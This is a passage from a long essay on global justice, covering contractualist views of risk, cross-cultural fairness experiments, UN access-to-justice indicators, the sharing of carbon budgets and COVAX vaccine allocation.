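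The ex ante view also has disturbing implications. Suppose a government selects 8,000 people by lottery and kills them in medical experiments that give everyone else an extra day of life. Before the draw, people's prospects are almost the same as in the original case. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage, and nobody could justify the experiment to someone whose name had been drawn. The vaccine is different because nobody ever kills a known victim. Korbinian Rüger still argues, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, that the ex ante view has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept, and he recommends an ex post approach.

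*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses a choice between releasing a hazard over Florida or over California. In Florida, Bob Johnson would certainly lose a leg. In California, forty million people would each face a small risk of death. Suppose the hazard would kill exactly one of them, each equally likely to be the victim. If the victim would lose 40 years of life, each Californian's expected loss is about half a minute. Bob's loss is greater than that, so an ex ante contractualist has to choose California, even though someone would die there to save Bob's leg. A utilitarian and an ex post contractualist would both choose Florida.

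Public health officials face a related choice between protecting 1,000 people who each have a 10% risk of death, which would save about 100 lives, and protecting ten million people who each have a 1 in 10,000 risk, which would save about 1,000. On the ex ante view, which compares people's claims by the risk each person faces beforehand, a person in the smaller group has a far stronger claim. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that this view fits people's intuitions in many such cases but may never fit all of them.

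Refusing to add up small losses also has a drawback, since it can require people to spend a huge sum to save one person. A comment on *If contractualism, then AMF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a woman called Mary, who will die painfully unless Americans spend about a billion dollars on her cure. Split among 330 million people, that is $3 each. No one's objection to paying $3 is as strong as Mary's objection to dying, so contractualism seems to require them to pay. Split among everyone in the world, the cost would be about 12 cents each. A contractualist can reply that the same billion dollars might save many other people whose objections are as strong as Mary's, and that when objections are equally strong, the number of people who hold them may decide the matter. But if the only alternative is to let people keep their money, they are still required to pay.

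The verdict also depends on what the modest benefit is. An average gain of one day might come from a small chance of escaping a disease that would otherwise take 40 years of life. In that case, about 548,000 people would die without the policy and 8,000 with it. An ex post contractualist would then compare one person's death with another's, and could approve the policy if the number of deaths can decide between equally strong claims. Such a contractualist can permit ambulances on the same grounds, although some will hit pedestrians.

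In practice, people rarely face equal risks. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that Frick's method of splitting a large policy into identical gambles does not work for many routine activities. Suppose scientists discover that the one-in-a-million risk was only an average, and that it falls entirely on eight million people with a certain gene. Each carrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so the policy would still kill about 8,000 people. But a carrier faces an expected loss of about 15 days for a gain of one day, so an ex ante contractualist would switch from approving the policy to rejecting it. The discovery also lets the planner exempt the carriers. Then nobody dies, and the policy is acceptable under all three theories. If the deaths are truly random, however, no test can identify the victims beforehand, and a planner who knows all the odds must still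 choose between the theories.

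## Do people in different societies mean the same thing by justice?

Weighing an extra day of life against a small risk of death for eight billion people assumes that a day of life has the same value everywhere. Some political theorists doubt that there is a common measure for most of what policies distribute, because people in different societies attach different meanings to schooling, work or medical care. If they are right, a planner with an exact rule for fair shares would still not know what to count. Economists have tested part of this claim by asking people in 60 countries to make the same decision about other people's money.

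### Walzer on bread and doctors

The American theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that goods get their meanings from particular societies, and that once we understand what a good means to people, we know how they should distribute it. Bread can be food, the body of Christ, a symbol of the Sabbath or a gift to a guest, so a priest can't use a rule for rationing loaves in a famine to decide who may take communion. Medieval Christians thought everyone needed salvation. The Church put a priest in every parish, while doctors mostly treated patients who could pay. Modern Europeans pay for doctors out of taxes and leave salvation to the individual. Walzer thought each arrangement made sense given what people believed they needed.

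In Walzer's theory, it is unjust to use one good to get another if the shared meaning of the second good forbids it, as when a rich man buys a verdict. A society is just if its members live by the understandings they share. Walzer thought a political community was about the largest group that could have common meanings, so in his view medical care has no single meaning for all of humanity. Nagel held that people in different countries lack a common authority, and Walzer's theory implies that they also lack a common understanding of the goods to be distributed.

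Walzer accepted that, under his theory, if everybody in a village really believes in caste, a division of the grain that favours the high castes is just in that village. But he doubted that people at the bottom of such systems often share the belief. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in a 1983 review that Americans have no shared view about whether medical care should depend on money, so a legislator who has to decide that question can't get an answer from Walzer's theory. Dworkin also thought that people should be able to use justice to criticise their society's customs, which they can't do if the customs define justice.

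Walzer himself thought the differences had limits. *Thick and Thin* (1994) begins with marchers in Prague in 1989 carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer saw them on the news and understood the signs at once. The marchers wanted impartial law enforcement and an end to arbitrary arrests and privileges for party officials. He called demands like these "thin" morality, which people can recognise across borders, and contrasted it with the "thick" morality of a particular society. He would happily have marched in Prague, but he didn't think sharing the marchers' demands qualified him to design a Czech health service. If Walzer is right, people everywhere agree enough about justice to rule out some policies, but not enough to choose the best one.

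### Is a church worth as much as a school?

The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf proposed that in a just world, a child from rural Mozambique would be as likely to become a senior executive at a Swiss bank as the child of such an executive. Bernard Boxill had already objected to goals of this kind in 1987. Societies have different standards of success, and some do not rank bank executives especially high. A planner who equalised everyone's chances of getting such jobs would be treating one culture's ambitions as the whole world's.

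David Miller, a British theorist who favours equality within countries, treated this as a measurement problem. Barry and Valentini quote him asking how we could judge whether a child in one country has better opportunities than a child in another if education takes different forms in each. He also imagined two villages, one with a football pitch and the other with a tennis court, and we can reasonably say they have equal sports facilities. But if one has a school but no church and the other a church but no school, hardly anyone would call them equal in "facilities for the mind and spirit". How broadly to describe the facilities depends on which differences matter to people. Miller thinks fellow citizens share a public culture that settles this, but humanity as a whole has no such culture.

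Simon Caney answered Boxill by proposing that people should have equal chances of reaching positions with a comparable standard of living, judged by an account of basic human interests. This proposal does not require assuming that people in different societies should want the same jobs. Moellendorf later named a range of goods, including income, leisure, health, security and education, and argued that where people start in life should not affect their chances of having them.

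Caney also pointed out that Miller's problem arises inside countries. Both villages could be in Nigeria, where religious groups disagree about what a good education is, and egalitarians would still expect the Nigerian government to compare the villages. Barry and Valentini agree, and suggest measuring goods that matter on almost any view of a decent life, such as food, shelter, basic freedoms and schooling. They cite the philosopher Leif Wenar's advice to set aside the difficult comparisons and make people equal in ways that they are clearly unequal now.

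This is a strong reply to Miller in particular, because he accepts such comparisons within a country. He could say that citizens have a parliament to choose a measure for them. That is true, but then the world lacks a way to choose a measure, and it may not need a common meaning of justice.

A list of widely valued goods does not settle every comparison. Suppose that, on average, children in country P get 12 years of schooling and live to 82, children in Q get 4 years and live to 60, and children in R get 10 years and live to 84. P's children do better than Q's however much weight we give to schooling or long life. Whether they do better than R's depends on the weights. The planner can rank some pairs of countries but not others (a partial ordering), which is enough to justify helping Q. But each addition to the list can undo a comparison. If religious life counts too, and Q's children have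 more of it, P's children no longer do better on every item. A planner who wants clear comparisons therefore has to leave some goods out, and the people who value those goods most will object. Barry and Valentini allow that difficulties like these might bring the policies of global egalitarians closer to those of their critics.

Barry and Valentini also question whether disagreement between countries deserves more respect than disagreement within one. Rawls wanted liberal countries to tolerate decent but illiberal ones. The two reply that if the reason is that liberals cannot show that people in those countries are unreasonable, then liberals cannot show that a minority at home with the same beliefs is unreasonable either. Rawls would then have trouble justifying liberal principles even within a single state.

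### Six dollars for one of two workers

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on how much people's ideas of fairness differ between countries. The researchers added it to the 2018 Gallup World Poll, with about 65,800 respondents in 60 countries that contain about 80% of the world's population. Each respondent was a spectator, someone who decides about other people's money and gets none of it. Two real workers, recruited online, had finished a job, and one had earned $6 and the other nothing. The spectator could leave the payments alone or redistribute them. The researchers adjusted the sums for prices in each country.

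They randomly assigned each spectator to one of three versions. In the Luck version, a lottery had decided who earned the $6. In the Merit version, the money had gone to the more productive worker. The Efficiency version also used a lottery, but half of any money the spectator moved was lost.

| Spectator's choice | Luck and Merit | Efficiency | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | $6 and $0 | $6 and $0 | 1 |
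| Redistribute some | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3.60 and $1.20 | 0.5 |
| Make equal | $3 and $3 | $2 and $2 | 0 |

In the 2020 draft, basing earnings on performance instead of luck raised the average Gini coefficient by 0.26, while making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.05. Country averages ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 in the Luck version and from about 0.6 to 0.9 in the Merit version, so countries differed mostly in how their spectators treated luck. Spectators in Norway, Canada and the Netherlands did the most to undo its effects, and those in China, Vietnam and India did the least. People nearly everywhere were more willing to let a worker keep the money if that worker had performed better, although this made much less difference in India and China than in Canada or Australia.

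The researchers sort people into three types. Egalitarians divide the money equally in both versions, meritocrats equalise only the results of luck, and libertarians accept inequality from either source. Each spectator saw only one version, so the researchers can't tell which type any one person is, but they can estimate each type's share in a country by comparing the groups. Suppose 35% of spectators accept inequality in the Luck version and 80% accept it in the Merit version. The country then has 35% libertarians, 20% egalitarians and 45% meritocrats. This assumes that nobody would accept inequality from a lottery but reject it when it comes from better work.

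*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Norway and the United States have similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. Across the 60 countries, the share of meritocrats ranges from close to zero to roughly 60%. It is small in China, India and many poorer countries, and tends to rise with national income (correlation 0.62). The researchers do not know whether meritocratic institutions teach people to be meritocrats or meritocrats build such institutions.

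The newest versions of the study have similar findings. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) conclude that countries disagree largely about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. They find that the meritocratic view is most common in the West, but that the other two views also have substantial support in many countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. According to *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the findings, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance.

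Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians also live within the same society, and a person may change type while growing up. Almås and colleagues describe experiments in which most Norwegian ten- and eleven-year-olds were egalitarians, but from about two years later most children were meritocrats. A separate study of Norwegian 15-year-olds found more egalitarians among those from poor and less educated families. These findings are a problem for Walzer's theory, which needs each society to have its own understanding of justice, and they support Caney's point that states contain the same disagreements as the world.

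### Why leave a lottery winner with everything?

A spectator in Chengdu and a spectator in Oslo might make opposite choices because they mean different things by "fair", because they give different weights to the same principles, or because they believe different things about the facts. A planner would have to respond differently to each. Better information could remove a difference in beliefs, and a compromise might suit people who weigh shared principles differently, but neither would help much if people mean different things by "fair".

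These explanations are hard to separate when people disagree about luck itself. Bertil Tungodden, who co-wrote the study, told Science Norway (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*) that people in some cultures don't think luck exists, because everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who believes that a lottery rewards past good deeds could let the winner keep the $6 because she thinks he has earned it. She would then share the Norwegians' principle that people should keep what they deserve, and disagree with them only about how lotteries work.

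People's choices may also not reflect what they think is fair. In a follow-up study, adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to change unequal rewards for two children. *Fair or Unfair?*, an article from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that adults in both places thought children should learn that life is not always fair. This belief was stronger in Shanghai, and adults who held it more strongly accepted more inequality. But an adult who leaves one child with nothing to teach this lesson presumably thinks the result is unfair, much as a Norwegian would. The researchers suggest that the wish to teach it may partly explain the greater tolerance of inequality in Shanghai, so at least some of the gap between the two places probably doesn't come from different meanings of fairness.

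### Separating meanings, weights and beliefs

Almås and colleagues state the three fairness views as formulas, which helps to show what an experiment can tell apart. Suppose worker A weaves 2 baskets and worker B weaves 3. By luck, A's buyer pays $9 a basket and B's pays $4, so A earns $18 and B earns $12, for a total of $30. On the egalitarian view, each worker gets half, $15. On the meritocratic view, they share the total in proportion to output, so A gets two fifths, $12, and B gets $18. On the libertarian view, each keeps what their buyer paid, $18 for A and $12 for B.

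In the study's model, a spectator chooses the amount *y* for the worker who earned nothing so as to make this score as high as possible:

−*β*(*y* − *m*)² − (*cy*)².

Here *m* is what the spectator thinks that worker should fairly get, *β* is the weight on fairness compared with efficiency, and *c* is the cost of moving money, which is 0 in the Luck and Merit versions and 1 in the Efficiency version. When *c* is 0, the best choice is *y* = *m*, whatever *β* is. When *c* is 1, it is *y* = *mβ*/(*β* + 1). Two spectators who both think $2 is fair in the Efficiency version would ideally give $1 if *β* is 1 and $1.80 if *β* is 9. The nearest options on offer are $1.20 and $2. They would make the same choice in the Luck version, so comparing the versions separates what people think is fair from how much efficiency they will give up for it. The effect of the cost was small, which suggests that countries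 differ mainly in *m*.

But *m* can combine several principles. A spectator who gives the lottery loser $1.50 may think that equality and the winner's claim both count. With one choice per person, researchers cannot distinguish a country full of such people from one divided between strict egalitarians and libertarians. They can tell the two apart by having each person make several choices. In a 2007 experiment with students, Cappelen and colleagues matched each participant with several others and varied how much the players had invested and how lucky their returns were. Comparing one person's divisions of the money across these cases shows whether that person follows a single rule or balances several.

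The experiment removes differences in belief by telling everyone exactly why one worker earned more, but outside the laboratory people have to guess. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that limited information can make meritocrats look like other types. Suppose that performance decides the winner in 20% of pairs and a lottery decides in the rest. People then receive a report, of a kind that is right three times out of four, that performance decided a particular pair. The probability that it did is 43%. A meritocrat who forgets how rare such pairs are will put it at 75% and leave the winner with everything, as a libertarian would. Another who ignores the report will put it at 20% and divide equally, as an egalitarian would. These two meritocrats have the same idea of justice and differ only in their estimates of the probability, so learning to calculate it correctly could bring them to agree.

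Beliefs about why some people are rich also vary a great deal. The 2018 poll asked respondents whether the rich in their country had worked harder, been luckier, behaved more selfishly or broken the law more often. *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) used answers from 26,000 people and found that those who thought the rich had got ahead through selfishness were more likely to call inequality unfair and to support redistribution. In many countries people disagreed sharply about whether the rich were selfish. In the 2020 draft, these beliefs were uncorrelated with what people did as spectators, but policy attitudes were related to both. If a survey asks only whether the government should reduce inequality, we therefore can't tell from the answers whether people disagree about what is fair or about why some people are rich.

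None of these designs directly tests whether people mean different things by "justice", because a spectator can divide money without using the word. Researchers can get closer by studying how people interpret a task. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In one game, a player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, players often refused offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there can oblige people to repay it whenever the giver chooses, so players may have seen a generous offer as a debt. Almås and colleagues note that the extent of market trade and the gains from cooperation in a society predicted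 how people played, while their individual characteristics did not.

The Orma, herders in Kenya, played a different game, in which people pay into a common fund. They soon named it after the *harambee*, a village collection for projects such as schools, and gave generously. They evidently understood the game's rules but also applied those of the *harambee*. This fits Walzer's view that people take their standards from local practices, though an outsider who hears about *harambee* can easily see why contributing would be fair.

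Survey researchers can check whether people use a rating scale in the same way. Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in their government, and the Chinese respondents reported having more. The researchers also asked everyone to rate how much say the imaginary people in several short stories had. After they used these ratings to correct for different standards, the order reversed. The same method could show whether "very unfair" is a stronger complaint in Japan than in Brazil, provided that people in both countries understand the stories alike. To learn whether two people share a concept, though, researchers would also have to show each the other's reasons. If the Chinese spectator admits that the loser's bad luck counts for something, and the Norwegian admits that it matters who won, they are probably weighing the same considerations.

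### From two workers to the whole world

Six dollars is a small sum for many people, and spectators might decide more carefully about larger ones. However, *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025), in which respondents decided real monthly earnings, found that high stakes did not significantly change measured fairness preferences. The effect of translation is harder to check. Gallup's interviewers had to explain a lottery, an online job and a bonus in dozens of languages, and back-translation cannot guarantee that a word for "luck" has the same associations as the original.

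The wording of the options also matters, because the spectator may "leave it as it is" or "redistribute", which makes doing nothing the easy choice. Someone who thinks strangers should not interfere with other people's pay would leave the $6 alone even if she thought the lottery was a bad way to pay people. A Chinese spectator's choice might therefore show respect for an existing arrangement more than approval of inequality. Researchers could test this by giving each worker $3 and asking spectators whether to transfer everything to the lottery winner.

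Dividing a payment between two workers is also very different from designing a tax system, because there are no families to support, past wrongs to repair or future jobs that depend on the result. The choices have some connection with politics, since spectators who created less inequality also wanted their governments to redistribute more. But Fehr and Wu point out in *An agenda for real world fairness* that anyone who applies fairness research to real institutions needs to know whom people compare themselves with, such as coworkers or neighbours. The experiment fixes the comparison by presenting only two workers. A farmer in Ethiopia might resent a neighbour's second cow and never think about salaries in Zurich, but having a phone could lead him to think about them constantly.

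The poll's policy questions were about inequality within the respondent's own country, so the answers don't show what people think citizens of different countries owe each other. A few newer surveys cover this. *Public International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre 2025) found that support for global policies increased when people came to see them as likely, and that support for international policies fell only slightly when fewer countries took part. The first result suggests that some people oppose global redistribution because they believe it will never happen, so their opposition is weak evidence of whether they think it is just.

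Even perfect data on people's opinions about justice would not show whether those opinions are right. People in more unequal countries accepted more inequality in the experiment, and the researchers cannot say which causes the other. If people accept inequality because they are used to it, a planner who gave each country as much inequality as its citizens would accept would be using the effects of past injustice to justify continuing it. Personal experience also changes people's views. In an experiment that Almås and colleagues cite, people who had lost a tournament later redistributed significantly more to losers in similar situations. They may have learned something true about luck, or become biased in favour of losers. Researchers can measure the change, but a planner would still need a reason to prefer the opinions people held before they lost or the ones they held afterwards.

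## What happened when institutions made justice a target for the world?

Governments made justice a worldwide goal before there was agreement about fairness. In 2015 the members of the United Nations promised access to justice for everyone by 2030. Climate researchers have calculated each country's fair share of the carbon dioxide that people can still emit, and courts have started to use such figures. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote a rule for sharing COVID-19 vaccines among countries. All three attempts produced numbers, so we can compare their aims with the results.

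### Three ways to count access to justice

The UN promise is target 16.3 of the Sustainable Development Goals. It commits governments to promote the rule of law nationally and internationally and to "ensure equal access to justice for all". The target contains no number. UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) lists three indicators that the UN uses to track it:

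- 16.3.1 is the share of victims of violence in the past 12 months who reported it to the authorities or another officially recognised body.
- 16.3.2 is the share of prisoners who have not been sentenced.
- 16.3.3 is the share of people with a dispute in the past two years who got access to a formal or informal way of resolving it.

At first the UN had only the two indicators about crime. AfricLaw's *On Indicator 16.3.3 of SDG 16.3* (2021) objects that they rest on a theory in which access to justice is mainly about people's dealings with the state. In 2020 the UN added the third indicator, which covers disputes with landlords, employers, relatives and neighbours. These make up most legal problems. According to UNDP, the UN's development agency, the figures come from household surveys about people's experiences, not their general opinion of the courts. The calculation excludes people who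 did not want help. If 1,000 people had a dispute, 400 used a court or mediator and 200 chose to manage without one, the score is 400 out of 800, or 50%.

None of the three indicators measures whether anyone got a just result. A woman who reports an assault counts as a success even if the police ignore her, and so does a tenant who loses in court because the landlord bribed the judge. The indicators also don't assess whether the law itself is just. If a country's law assigned all farmland to one family and its courts enforced that law promptly, its landless labourers could still have excellent access to justice by all three measures. So the indicators cover parts of procedural and corrective justice but almost nothing of distributive justice, the main concern of the definability objection. They also omit the rule of law between countries, which the target mentions.

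### Where 5.1 billion comes from

In 2019 the Task Force on Justice, a group of ministers and experts, reported in *Justice for All* that 5.1 billion people, two thirds of humanity, lacked meaningful access to justice. The World Justice Project, a research organisation in Washington, built the estimate from three groups of people.

| Group | People | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme injustice | 253 million | People in modern slavery, stateless people, and people living where it is too dangerous to seek justice |
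| Unsolved legal problems | 1.5 billion | Victims who did not report a crime, and people with civil or administrative problems they cannot resolve |
| Excluded from what the law offers | 4.5 billion | People without legal identity, formal work, or proof of their housing or land rights |

The groups add up to about 6.25 billion people, and the researchers subtracted more than a billion because many people belong to several groups. The first two groups contain at most 1.75 billion people, so at least 3.3 billion of the 5.1 billion are included only because they lack a document, a formal job or a property title. That is a real disadvantage, since a street trader without a contract has little to show a court. But she adds as much to the total as a man held in slavery, and the total depends more on informal work and housing than on courts.

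The narrower estimate of 1.4 billion people with unmet civil justice needs is easier to act on. World Justice Project researchers have broken it down for 104 countries and calculated indicator 16.3.3 for more than 60. But a UNDP team writing for IISD, a Canadian research institute, said that little was known about what unresolved legal problems cost people or which remedies work best. In a May 2026 newsletter, World Justice Project staff still used the figure of "more than 5 billion". Nobody has redone that estimate in seven years, so it cannot show whether access has improved.

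### Courts under pressure

Prison statistics do allow a comparison over time. According to the UN Statistics Division, 3.6 million of the world's 11.6 million prisoners in 2024 had not been sentenced, and the share has stayed at about 30% since 2015. The share fell from 41% to 31% in Latin America and the Caribbean but rose from about half to almost 60% in Central and Southern Asia. The agencies responsible for the other two indicators submitted no account of progress for the 2026 report.

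According to IISD's summary of UNDP's *Global Progress Report on Sustainable Development Goal 16* (2025), 56% of countries now report on at least one target under that goal, up from 23% in 2019, but no target is on course for 2030. *Target 16.3*, from the civil-society project SDG16 Now, describes progress on access to justice as stagnant at best.

The World Justice Project also scores 143 countries each year on the rule of law. Its *Global Press Release 2026* (2026) reports that scores fell in 62% of countries and rose in 38%, the ninth year in a row in which declines outnumbered improvements. World Justice Project (2025) found declines in 68% the year before. La Opinión's *Índice mundial alerta sobre retroceso del Estado de derecho* (2026) reports that in the latest index, civil justice weakened in 64% of countries, criminal justice in 58%, and the courts' ability to limit governments in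 63%. The United States fell ten places in civil justice, to 47th.

The World Justice Project blames presidents and ministers who exceed their powers and governments that exert undue influence over the courts. If that is right, target 16.3 is failing mainly because the governments that promised to strengthen the courts are the ones that strong courts would restrain. A better definition of access to justice would not stop a president from dismissing judges. Lack of money is also an obstacle. The Task Force estimated that basic justice services cost about $20 per person a year in low-income countries, and that two billion people live in countries that cannot afford even half the cost of such services. Lack of knowledge is a smaller obstacle, and vagueness about what justice means is smaller still, because people can recognize a clear injustice, such as a man waiting three years in jail for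 a trial over a stolen bicycle, without a theory of justice.

### Dividing what is left of the carbon budget

Climate policy comes much closer to distributive justice. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit with a given chance of keeping warming below some limit. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international team of scientists, estimated that the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C was 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. That is about four years of current emissions.

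Three rules dominate the debate about how to share allowable emissions. One gives every person an equal amount. A second also counts past emissions, so countries that have already used more than their share get less. The third assigns cuts according to ability to pay. A rough calculation for the United States and India, using round figures for fossil fuels only, shows how much the rules' results differ.

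| Rule (billion tonnes left from 2026) | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | 7 | 30 |
| Equal per person, counting emissions since 1990 | −140 | 165 |
| Cuts in proportion to national income, at market exchange rates | −80 | 52 |
| Cuts in proportion to national income, adjusted for local prices | 5 | 14 |

The first row divides the remaining budget of 170 billion tonnes by population. The United States has 4.2% of the world's people and India has 17.8%. The second row adds the roughly 1,100 billion tonnes emitted since 1990, which makes 1,270 billion to share. The American share is about 53 billion, but Americans have already emitted about 195 billion. India's share is about 226 billion, and Indians have emitted about 60 billion.

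The last two rows assume that emissions would otherwise stay at today's level until 2050. The world would then emit 950 billion tonnes, so it has to avoid 780 billion. With about 26% of world income at market exchange rates, the United States would have to avoid 203 billion tonnes, far more than the 122 billion it would emit. After adjusting for what money buys in each country, its share of world income is only about 15%, and it could still emit a little. Both rows follow the same principle, but the choice of income measure changes the amount the United States must avoid by 85 billion tonnes. Assuming level emissions is also harsh on India, because its emissions would probably have grown.

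Published studies use more careful versions of these rules, with similar results. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (2025), by Mark Dekker and colleagues, describes how a country's fair allowance changes with the principle and with the many smaller choices needed to apply it. In 2020 the US Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, combined past responsibility with ability to pay and concluded that the United States should cut emissions to 195% below their 2005 level by 2030. It proposed to make 70 percentage points of that cut at home and the other 125 by paying for cuts abroad. The EU's scientific advisers reported in 2023 that, under some principles of fairness, the EU had already used up its share.

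### How governments choose a rule

No institution has the authority to choose among these rules. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target. Under later guidance, it should also explain why the target is fair. Switzerland correctly pointed out in 2015 that it produced only 0.1% of global emissions, but almost any small country could use the same argument to excuse itself. India stresses, also correctly, that it has about 17% of the world's people and caused only about 4% of past emissions.

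*On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations* (2010), by the economist Andreas Lange and colleagues, reports a survey of people involved in the negotiations. The fairness rules that respondents said each country supported were largely the ones that would cost that country less. A government's choice of rule is therefore weak evidence of what justice requires, though the choice may still be sincere and the rule correct. A poor country, for example, may benefit from counting past emissions and also be right to count them.

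The conflict between rules matters more for some countries than others. The largest American allowance in the table is 7 billion tonnes, which would last about a year and a half at current rates. The United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, would have to cut emissions very fast under any of the rules, so the missing definition isn't what stops it from acting. For India, the allowances range from about four years of current emissions to more than fifty, so a planner would have to choose a rule. Uncertainty in scientists' estimates of the budget adds to the difficulty, but the budget's size also depends on how much risk people will accept, which is partly a moral question.

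A country with a negative allowance can meet it only by paying others to emit less or by removing carbon from the air, so money becomes the obstacle once the definition is settled. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, richer countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year for poorer ones by 2035. Many developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year.

Some courts have used an estimate of a country's fair share of emissions without deciding which rule for sharing them is right. The German government's environmental advisers had calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020, assuming equal shares per person and a warming limit of 1.75°C. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court used that figure to show that the existing climate law would leave far too little of the budget for the 2030s. The judges accepted that the figure was uncertain and that emissions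 could be shared in other ways, but said this did not allow the government to ignore the budget. Parliament then raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65% and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

### Equal percentages or greatest need

WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations led COVAX, a scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines jointly and sharing them among countries. Sharma, Kawa and Gomber call it an unprecedented global collaboration. The allocation rule that WHO (2020) published that September had two phases. In phase 1, every participating country would receive doses for 3% of its population, enough for front-line health and care workers in most countries, and then more until it reached 20%. In phase 2, if vaccine was still very scarce, countries at greater risk would receive doses faster. WHO proposed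 to judge risk by how quickly the virus was spreading, whether influenza was also circulating, how good the health system was and how full the hospitals were.

Giving every country doses for the same percentage of its population meets some countries' needs better than others'. About 29% of people in Japan are over 65, so doses for 20% of its population would leave out almost a third of them. In Niger, where fewer than 3% of people are over 65, the same percentage would cover everyone in that age group and many younger people. WHO knew that the number of people at risk varied and called 20% a minimum. It also gave three practical reasons for the rule: nobody could predict where the pandemic would be worst, manufacturers could plan for known quantities, and governments would be more willing to join if they knew what they would get. The last reason has little to do with what anyone was due,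 because WHO was partly designing a rule that rich countries would accept.

In *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation* (2020), the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues criticised equal percentages because they thought it was a mistake to treat countries in very different situations alike. They proposed the Fair Priority Model instead. According to *Priority of Vaccination of the Population against COVID-19*, the model considers deaths and lasting damage from the virus, indirect harm from overstretched health care, and economic harm. In the first phase, doses go where each prevents the most years of life lost to early death. The second phase also considers poverty and lost national income, and the third gives priority to countries where the virus is spreading fastest.

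Suppose two countries have 10 million people each and there is enough vaccine for 600,000 people. In the first country the virus is spreading, and each vaccination saves 0.1 years of life on average. In the second it is under control, and each saves 0.01. Under WHO's rule, each country gets enough for 3% of its people, which saves 33,000 years of life in total. Under the Fair Priority Model, the first country gets vaccine first, which could save as many as 60,000 years, though doses would go to the second country as soon as they did more good there.

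*Combatting Covid-19* criticizes the model as unethically selective because it ranks early deaths as worse than later ones instead of valuing every life equally. This objection is serious, since a planner who counts years of life will save one 40-year-old before two 80-year-olds. The article also argues that the model has very little to do with allocation between countries. That criticism seems unfair, because years of life saved per dose is a way to rank countries.

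The Fair Priority Model's greater weakness was its need for data. WHO had considered using mortality rates in phase 2 but left them out because countries' data were missing or inconsistent. A country that recorded few of its deaths would have looked safer than it was, and the model would have sent it fewer doses. Giving each country doses for an equal percentage of its people requires only a population count, though better data would make the model more attractive.

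### What COVAX delivered

Neither rule governed most of the world's vaccine doses. In December 2021, the independent experts who checked COVAX's allocations reported in WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* that they had approved only 730 million doses, while countries had administered about 8 billion. So even a perfect rule would have applied to fewer than one dose in ten. COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not pass 1 billion until January 2022.

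Rich governments had bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers. Mariângela Simão, a senior WHO official, told the Pulitzer Center that such deals were "a danger in a way" to the plan. She said many negotiations were already under way when COVAX began. In 2021 India halted exports from COVAX's largest supplier. The checking group at WHO said that donors had reserved many doses for particular countries, and that manufacturers' demands for protection against lawsuits kept vaccines from some of the most vulnerable people.

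The rule itself caused some of the unfairness because it ignored what countries had bought elsewhere, so rich participants could claim their percentage too. The Associated Press reported that in June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, more than twice what it sent that month to the whole of Africa. Under the Fair Priority Model, those doses would almost certainly have gone elsewhere. By December COVAX had moved towards allocation by need, though it had not adopted that model. Where it could, it was directing its limited supply to countries with low vaccination rates that probably had no other source.

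COVAX's money arrived too late to help much. Usher (2023) reported in *Gavi commits USD 1.65 billion for COVID vaccines* that by July 2023 COVAX had $2.7 billion unspent and demand was close to zero. A planner with the same sum in mid-2020 could have reserved factory capacity before other buyers did.

When COVAX closed in December 2023, it had still delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies and prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths in lower-income participants, according to Gavi (2023). In those countries, 57% of people had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. Gavi (2023) reported in a board update that coverage was 72% among older adults, whose vaccination matters more for preventing deaths. COVAX mattered most in the poorest countries, where its doses prevented three quarters of the deaths averted by vaccines, according to Health Policy Watch.

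### Was a rough definition enough?

The COVAX rule was crude, but following it would have saved many more people. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), by Oliver Watson and colleagues, estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had vaccinated 20% of its people by the end of 2021. The Fair Priority Model might have been a better rule, but choosing a second-best rule probably did much less harm than failing to follow it. The German climate case supports the same conclusion. The judges relied on a disputed share of the carbon budget to reject a law, but the law was inadequate under any plausible share.

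Target 16.3 is weaker evidence. It gave governments a common aim, and in 2021 some of them formed the Justice Action Coalition to close the justice gap. The coalition's *Justice Action Update #10* describes its plans up to 2030. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Closing the Justice Gap* (2026) credits a decade of worldwide effort with more accountable courts, new digital services and better data. However, these are mostly changes in what institutions do, and the rule-of-law scores fell over much of the same period.

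### When the number replaces the aim

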